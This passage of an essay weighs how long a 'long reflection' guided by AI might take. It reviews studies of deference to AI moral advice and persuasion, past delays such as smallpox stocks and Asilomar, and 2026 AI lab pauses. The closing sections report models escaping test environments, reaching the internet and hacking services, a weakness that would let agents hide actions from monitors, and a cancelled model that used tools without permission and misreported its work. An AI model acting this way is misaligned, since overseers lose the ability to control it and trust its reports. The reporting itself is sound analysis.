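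His answer depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, he thinks they are worth caring about by definition, so people should revise any preferences that conflict with them. If there are none, AI should look for a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if 50 per cent of people would become totalists, 30 per cent would count only the interests of existing people and 20 per cent would accept a critical-level view, the AI would act as though a parliament divided in those proportions were voting. This is fairer than imposing one theory, but the proportions would still depend on which path of reflection the AI assumed.

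### How the choice changes the length of the reflection

If people act only on conclusions that persuade them, and each conclusion builds on the one before, then

length of reflection = AI's thinking time + (number of unwelcome conclusions × years people need to accept each one)

Suppose AI needs five years to work out ten such conclusions, and people need a generation of 30 years to accept each. The reflection then takes 305 years, and would still take 300 if AI reached the conclusions instantly. It would take 65 years if people insisted on being persuaded of only two conclusions and deferred to AI on the rest, and five if they deferred on all ten. These numbers are invented, but under MacAskill's model a reflection lasting centuries remains plausible even if AI can do a thousand years of research in five.

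| Proposal | What AI does | Who decides questions of value | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill (2018) | Supplies arguments and experiences | People, who may gradually pass authority to AI | How fast people change their minds |
| Stein-Perlman | Gives advice that people defer to | Mostly left open | 5 to 10 years to build trustworthy AI |
| Redwood Research | Manages risks and strategy | People | AI on safety, people on values |
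| Bentham's Bulldog | Makes most high-stakes decisions | AI, except near Earth | Meeting the six conditions, then AI's own thinking |

Stein-Perlman's 5 to 10 years therefore cover the work of building AI worth deferring to, not the ethical reflection, which could come afterwards. One version of the plan would give the trusted systems more than three years to consider what to do next, and they could recommend waiting longer. Redwood Research guesses that systems no more capable than the best human experts might run over 30 times as fast as people. In three years, such a system could do about 90 years of consecutive thinking.

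Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is about whether to hand over power to AI and leaves open when. But his conditions imply a wait, because people would have to see AI handle smaller decisions successfully before trusting it with larger ones. Some of those tests can't be hurried, such as checking whether a society that followed AI's moral advice is still glad of it a generation later.

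## Evidence on whether people defer to AI advice

How long deliberation with AI would take depends partly on how readily people accept its advice. Researchers have tested this, but mostly on small decisions in which participants had little to lose.

Studies of "trust in AI" often mix three things: how reliable people say an AI system is, whether they change their answer after hearing its advice, and whether they let it decide. A minister might tell a pollster that she distrusts AI, revise a forecast after reading an AI system's analysis, and still refuse to let it decide whether to sign a treaty.

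Psychologists often measure advice-taking as the share of the distance a person moves towards the advice:

share moved = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the minister puts the chance that a rival will break a treaty at 20 per cent. Her AI adviser puts it at 60 per cent, and she revises her estimate to 30 per cent. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two original estimates, or 25 per cent of the way to the adviser's.

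Averages of this measure can mislead. Four ministers who each move a quarter of the way toward the AI's advice have the same average as one who adopts it completely and three who ignore it. The difference matters if that one minister makes the decision. The measure also can't distinguish someone who found the AI's reasons convincing from someone who deferred to it.

### Aversion and appreciation

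Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human, which the researchers called algorithm aversion. Myers and Everett (2025) summarise this pattern in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, writing that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

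Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's had not seen their adviser's mistakes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that people generally trust algorithms with objective, data-driven decisions but hesitate to trust them with subjective ones, especially moral ones.

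In a decision about settling other galaxies, people might accept an AI system's figures for how fast a probe can travel but reject its view of whom the probe should carry. People in Dietvorst's study became more cautious about an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. People deciding about other galaxies would never see the most important mistakes, because the results would take millions of years to arrive, so experience would not make them more cautious.

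### How people rate moral advice from AI

People tend to rate AI moral advice highly when they don't know who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to judge moral evaluations without knowing their source, and the participants preferred GPT-4's to those written by people. But the study used only ten pairs of answers, and university students wrote the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the preference to how the answers were written.

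Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues set GPT-4o a harder test by comparing its advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such tests because the dilemmas are so difficult. The raters were also members of the public, who might miss a subtle fault that a philosopher would notice.

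Meincke and colleagues addressed some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less, and used dilemmas published after the model's release. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time, but the preference was statistically significant only among the people recruited online, who chose it 60 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 56 per cent of the time and the business students 51 per cent.

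A good rating for advice on a newspaper dilemma is weak evidence that AI can answer the questions people would face in a long reflection. Both advisers may simply have given the conventional answer in clear prose. The ratings do suggest that most people could not tell from the quality of the writing that they should trust a human expert over AI.

People are more wary of advice when they know it comes from a machine. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 people saw dilemmas from the same column. Among those who saw no advice, 72.6 per cent said they would rather consult a human expert than AI. Two other groups read advice from both. In the group that was told the sources, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's advice, compared with 46.3 per cent in the group that was not.

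The fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent overstates how much people's trust grew, because the two groups answered different questions. One group said whom they would like to ask, and the other said which advice was more useful. A person could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to talk to a human. The comparison between the second and third groups is more reliable, and suggests that knowing the source reduced preference for the AI's advice by about 7 percentage points.

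In four experiments with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, such as killing one person to save five. Participants also expected AI to give utilitarian advice. Even when they agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

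This matters for the large questions about space because totalism is a form of the reasoning people distrust most, and they expect that reasoning from AI advisers in particular. If reflection did support filling galaxies with as many happy beings as possible, people might dismiss the conclusion as typical machine thinking.

### Following an adviser one doesn't trust

Low trust doesn't stop people from following advice. In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people a recommendation about the trolley problem (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). The recommendation affected their judgements whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human adviser.

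In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with more ordinary choices. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read advice to keep such promises or to break them. Half thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and half from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was altruistic, more trustworthy, but the two sources influenced their answers equally.

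In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma and then asked an AI system their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had secretly told the system to give useless advice. It advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and put three kinds of potted plant in the workspace. Participants who got the useless advice rated it about 70 points lower on a 100-point scale than the others rated the good advice.

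All participants then received sensible advice on the original dilemma, half of them in favour of the selfish option and half in favour of the generous one. The two kinds of advice pushed answers about 24 points apart among participants with the good adviser, and about 29 points apart among those who had seen the bad adviser fail badly minutes earlier. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the earlier failure had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice.

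This finding seems to conflict with older work on algorithm aversion. The results may differ because Dietvorst's participants had to decide whether to rely on a model before seeing its next forecast, whereas these participants could read the advice and judge it for themselves. People might refuse to commit in advance to an adviser with a bad record but still find its next piece of advice convincing.

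The third study tested whether the advice's influence depended on the reasons given. All 663 participants had a good adviser, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it. Another group read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

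People shifted about as far when the advice came without reasons as when it came with good ones. Those who read only the recommendation moved 7 points towards selfishness, and the reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points for those who also read good reasons. The difference was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could have missed a small effect. Absurd reasons instead moved people 7 points towards generosity. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

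The shifts were modest. Participants began about 25 points to the generous side of the midpoint, or 75 points from the selfish end of the scale, and shifted 7 to 10 points, roughly a tenth of that distance. Most people kept most of their original opinion, at least on the questions about uncles and laptops.

A quick check let people in the study reject absurd reasons, such as those involving sentient laptops or aliens, but it would be much less useful against a subtle error. The harmful arguments in a long reflection would look like good philosophy, with one false premise that few readers could identify. The study didn't give anyone bad but plausible reasons, so it can't show how often people would catch them.

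These results also complicate MacAskill's plan, in which AI supplies arguments and people judge them. People might believe that an argument had persuaded them when they would have accepted the AI's conclusion without it. They could then read every argument and make the final decision themselves, but still gain little of the moral understanding that Hills thinks deference fails to provide.

### Doctors, judges, officials and executives

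Leaders have expertise, responsibility and staff that online volunteers lack. Research on professionals suggests that these don't reliably protect people from bad advice and can make them refuse good advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45 per cent when the researchers had made it wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Even the most experienced radiologists often followed the wrong suggestion, although they could see the scan for themselves.

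In a more recent trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with some training in AI, a set of cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who were given deliberately wrong advice in some cases scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who were given none.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access may have helped so little because some doctors did not know how to use GPT-4 and others stayed with their first opinion.

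From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, calculated from a simple checklist, when deciding whether to release people before trial. They did not have to follow it. The economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Leaders required to consult AI before an irreversible decision might likewise stop paying much attention to its advice after some years.

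Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to pursue families over childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the officials unusually cautious.

Consulting AI may make executives too confident. In a study published in Harvard Business Review in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse. The study covered only one share price over one month, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general, but the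 rise in confidence is worrying for decisions whose results nobody will see for a long time.

Logg's experiments included professionals in American national security, who are closer to the people who would advise on war and treaties. They moved less towards an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. Powerful people might therefore rely on AI advice too much or too little. A judge or security analyst who is proud of her own judgement has a reason to ignore advice that a radiologist with a queue of scans has a reason to accept.

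In the studies of doctors, executives and security analysts, researchers could tell whether a professional had relied on the adviser too much or too little by comparing the answers with a known result, such as a biopsy or a share price. Moral advice has no agreed test of this kind, so nobody could show whether a president was right to reject it.

### When AI sets out to persuade

An adviser may also have instructions to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI does this better than skilled humans. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

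The AI's human opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

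| Persuader | Shift in attitude, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies reliably did better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

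The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

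Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found that factual detail mattered more than a larger model or a message tailored to the reader, although studies of tailoring have had conflicting results.

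This may not contradict Landes and colleagues' finding that reasons hardly mattered, because the advice they tested was only four sentences long, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade. Each claim may persuade a little, or a long conversation may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case making more claims would be a better way to pass the "good enough" check.

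The fourth experiment bears on Bentham's Bulldog's doubt that people act on moral arguments. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the professionals raised it by 7 pence. So people do act on what AI tells them when it costs them no more than £1. The experiment can't show that they would give up meat or most of their income, the examples he used.

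These effects faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the professionals had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. The shifts in Dallas, which followed a whole weekend of discussion, faded in a similar way.

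The Dallas results were already a reason to wait several months and ask people again before acting on their answer. That safeguard would fail if AI kept talking to them during those months, as a personal adviser would, and nobody has measured the effect of ten months of daily persuasion.

### What people hand over in practice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask AI for on their own, outside experiments in which a researcher arranges for them to receive advice. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic when the study appeared.

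The researchers looked for three risks: that a conversation might give the user false beliefs, or that the user might hand over moral judgements, or decisions and actions that depend on personal values. A user who asks the AI whether she is a good person shows a moderate form of the second risk, and one who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance shows a severe form.

Each kind of severe case appeared in only one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. But at 100 million conversations a day, the scale Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, those rates would mean 10,000 to 100,000 conversations a day in which someone defers almost entirely to an AI's moral judgement.

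Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. People seem to defer to AI more when the question concerns values, although they say they want to defer less on such questions.

When users did hand over moral judgements, they almost always asked for the verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or should leave a partner, and they rarely argued with it. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgement and then disowning it, but they could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a user who regretted a judgement a year later.

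Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a higher share of positive ratings than other conversations. If companies train AI to win approval, they may make it more likely to give verdicts. An adviser that encourages people to reflect, as MacAskill wants, could lose customers to one that tells them what to do. Among rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could mean that people were coming to trust AI more, or only that different people were leaving ratings.

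Sharma and colleagues treat only some deference as harmful. People also defer to doctors, and someone who takes good advice may live more closely by her own values. Their figures measure how often people put themselves in a position where the AI's values could replace theirs, not how often the AI's values actually did.

Government decisions bind everyone, including people who would ignore AI advice in their own lives. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. In the European countries 51 per cent were in favour, as were 75 per cent in China, but 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Respondents may have been expressing annoyance with politicians more than confidence in machines. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few of them had ever asked an AI system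 for advice on anything difficult.

Polls like this are a poor guide to what people would accept. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, most participants who had seen no advice wanted a human adviser, but those who read the human and AI answers without knowing their sources slightly preferred the AI's. People who reject government by AI in a survey might still elect leaders who follow AI advice on nearly everything, especially if the leaders do not disclose this.

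### Whether rival leaders would defer

None of these studies observed heads of government making a contested and irreversible choice while a rival might act first, and some of the findings apply to that situation better than others. A leader's stated distrust of AI would be weak evidence that she was deciding for herself, since people's trust in an adviser did not match its influence on them, even when they had just watched it fail. Her experience would help, but perhaps only in part, as it did for the radiologists.

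Landes and colleagues suspect that people use the "good enough" check to save effort, so higher stakes should make a president deciding about another galaxy think harder. She could ask for opposing briefs and give her staff a year to look for faults. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points compared with 7.0). But extra effort would not help much if the analysis were far beyond what her staff could check, as the paper on his favourite problem was for the mathematician who could not follow it.

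Rivalry could make leaders defer to AI advice less or more. A leader would probably distrust advice from a system that her rival had built, however good it was. But she might follow her own system more closely than she wanted to, because a rival who acted on AI advice within minutes would gain an advantage if she took a month to consider hers. She would then be handing over decisions without trusting the AI any more than before, and experiments that measure trust, or how far people move towards advice, would not detect this.

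Rivals might instead all consult the same few models. If five leaders each accepted one system's recommendation because they found nothing obviously wrong with it, they would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently when they might only be repeating the system's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power in such a world by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A leader could partly protect herself by writing down her own view before asking the AI, so that her staff could calculate how far its advice had moved her.

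## How long real decisions have been put off

Governments, scientists and companies have sometimes postponed steps that might be hard or impossible to undo, for periods ranging from 11 days to more than 30 years. These delays are the best evidence of how long people can hold back and what they do with the time.

### Smallpox stocks since 1993

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the world free of smallpox in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept live samples of variola, the virus that causes the disease. Samples that are kept can still be destroyed later, but destroying them seemed, at least at first, to be irreversible.

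WHO originally planned to destroy the smallpox samples in 1993, but the destruction has never gone ahead. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the date was pushed back because the United States and other developed countries wanted to keep the virus for research in case the disease returned. MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again* notes that the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, has debated since 1986 whether to destroy the samples.

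| Date set | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1993, for destruction | WHO postponed it for more research |
| 1999, for destruction | The Assembly let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002, for destruction | The Assembly allowed more research and set no new date |
| 2011, for a review | The Assembly put off the decision for three years |
| 2014, for a decision | The Assembly set no date |

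The most important change came in 2002, when governments agreed in the World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) to choose a new date only when research results allowed them to reach consensus on one. Hanson worried about the same rule in the case of the long reflection, because it lets any determined minority prolong the delay. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly asked in 2007 for a major review of the research in 2010, so that governments could discuss it in 2011.

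The countries at the meeting argued for two days over whether to destroy the virus, according to press reports summarised by KFF, an American health-policy organisation. Iran led those that wanted it destroyed, who argued that the world would be safer without it. The United States and Russia led the campaign to keep it, arguing that scientists still needed it to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. The United States asked for five more years and was given three.

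The research has answered part of that question. By 2019, WHO's scientific advisers saw no need to keep live virus for new vaccine work beyond the studies already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests still required it, but thought that antiviral drugs did. *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that favours destruction, reports these findings. It also reports that by the 2024 Assembly, WHO's executive board had invited governments to consider whether and how the research should continue, but there was still no date for destruction.

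Research on smallpox also had a use that few people foresaw in 1993. From 2022, mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, spread to 110 countries, and many of them used vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox. But the vaccines are made from a different virus, vaccinia, so this success does not show that anyone needed to keep live smallpox.

While governments argued over whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox, destruction stopped being strictly irreversible. An American team had published a complete genome of the virus by 1994. PHM mistakenly says that scientists had not yet sequenced it in 1996, and concludes that destroying the stocks then would have prevented anyone from synthesising it now. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. A skilled laboratory could probably do the same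 with smallpox, so destroying the last stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good.

Throughout the delay, there has been some risk that the virus would escape. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom near Washington. Neither accident involved the two official stores, but PHM points out that inspectors keep finding things there to improve. If each year of storage carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, the chance over 31 years would be about 0.3 per cent. The true figure is unknown, so nobody can say whether what scientists learned was worth the risk.

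### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off.

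In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used bacteria to copy DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. The letter also proposed an international meeting for early the next year. It had no legal force.

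About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. After less than four days, they agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weakened to survive outside a laboratory. They thought a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes, should still wait.

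In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that made these ideas binding conditions for its grants. The moratorium had lasted seven months by the time of Asilomar, and the guidelines came 23 months after the letter.

Scientists didn't learn much about the dangers during those months, because it was hard to measure the risk of experiments that nobody was doing. They mostly agreed on how to proceed while still uncertain. The weakened bacteria were harder to make than many had expected, and Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama needed more than a year to produce a strain that NIH would approve. The reassuring evidence came later, from experiments under the new rules, and NIH relaxed those rules from 1978 as the evidence accumulated. The biologists could learn about some of the risks only by doing experiments, much as a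 government might learn a valley's value only by starting to build the dam, so they began with small, well-contained experiments.

Asilomar is also a narrow example of deliberation. Its organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda so that the meeting could settle the question of safety. This made agreement easier but left the questions about values to others.

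A more democratic delay followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research, and it set up a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study it. The panel heard scientists on both sides for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions, which the council made law in February 1977. As in Ireland, ordinary people came to understand a difficult subject within months. They also reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, although some scientists had feared a ban.

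Berg later doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar easily. In 1975, hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA. In a 2008 *Nature* essay, Berg wrote that scientists from public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

### Heritable genome editing: five years, then ten

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. The twins could pass the changes on to any children they have. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

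In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. They suggested that no country allow it for a fixed period of perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but before going ahead it should announce its plans, discuss them with other countries for perhaps two years, and establish that its own society broadly agreed. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research or treatments that change only the patient's own cells.

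The five years were therefore for public debate as well as safety research, which makes this proposal more like a long reflection on a small scale than Asilomar was. It led to no treaty or worldwide moratorium, but many countries already banned the practice. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, did not sign the call and favoured strict regulation instead.

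The proposed five years would have ended in 2024. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. They argued that the technique was still not safe enough and that most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease have other options, such as screening their embryos.

In the timing model, the remaining wait should shrink each year if a society makes steady progress. Here the recommended wait doubled after six years. This could mean that the problem proved harder than people had thought, or that different groups chose different round numbers. Neither proposal included a test for whether the wait had achieved its purpose. Both concerned something that few people urgently needed, yet the restraint was still not secure. In 2025 new American companies said they were researching whether embryo editing could be made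 safe for parents to use.

### The pauses at AI companies in 2026

AI companies, which have far more money at stake, have paused for far less time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

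OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to monitor more of its work. It estimated that monitored work would need about 20 per cent more computing. If staff could not rule out a suspected breach of a critical boundary within 30 minutes, they were supposed to stop the activity.

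OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers looked for evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave well. The company later said in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

Anthropic also paused some of its work after three of its models got into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber tests run by outsiders.

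OpenAI paused training again within weeks. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported the pause amid news that the company's agents had also probed government websites. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its controls so that a single failure would not let a model onto the internet. Some systems had not yet moved to the new controls, so the September incident doesn't prove that those controls failed, but it does show that the first pause had not fixed everything.

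The second pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, broke out and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no way out that they could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them.

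This is a better stopping rule than a date, because it depends on a test. But OpenAI designed the test and decided whether it had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

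OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) traces part of the problem to this independence. The developers wanted a model that would not give up when it met an obstacle, but it sometimes tried to use tools without permission and gave misleading accounts of what it had done.

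OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users. The decision applied only to this version, and Origo notes that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and build later models from it. The company therefore kept most of what it had made, despite giving up the launch date.

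### A planned delay at Anthropic

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, this one not prompted by an accident. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from thieves.

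According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company reported that during the delay dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. It also said staff had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in internal systems. The delay was still running as of early December, and Amodei had said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

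Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that a delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original date and the company alone decides when it is ready. The blog adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, and kept releasing products in the meantime. Its author still believes there was a real delay, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. That seems right, but the dispute shows how hard it would be for rivals to trust each other's pauses. Smallpox is easier to check because inspectors can at least visit the two buildings known to hold the virus.

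Even a real six-week delay to pretraining may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues in the meantime. That is the median estimate from a forecasting model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, and reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei admits that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the delay, though not all of it, while the model's estimate implies that it would make up about 95 per cent.

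Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a model more capable than its predecessors and using it to help make future models more capable. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if the policy continued throughout the period of fast progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

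Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap between his proposal and his company's practice to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Lifland expects that making every small improvement wait that long, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians of wide ranges.

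A pause that hardly delays danger can still make it less likely if people spend the time on safety. In the timing model's terms, Anthropic's engineers raised the learning rate by changing jobs. They could have changed jobs without postponing anything, but the delay removed one reason not to.

### Proposals to slow AI for years

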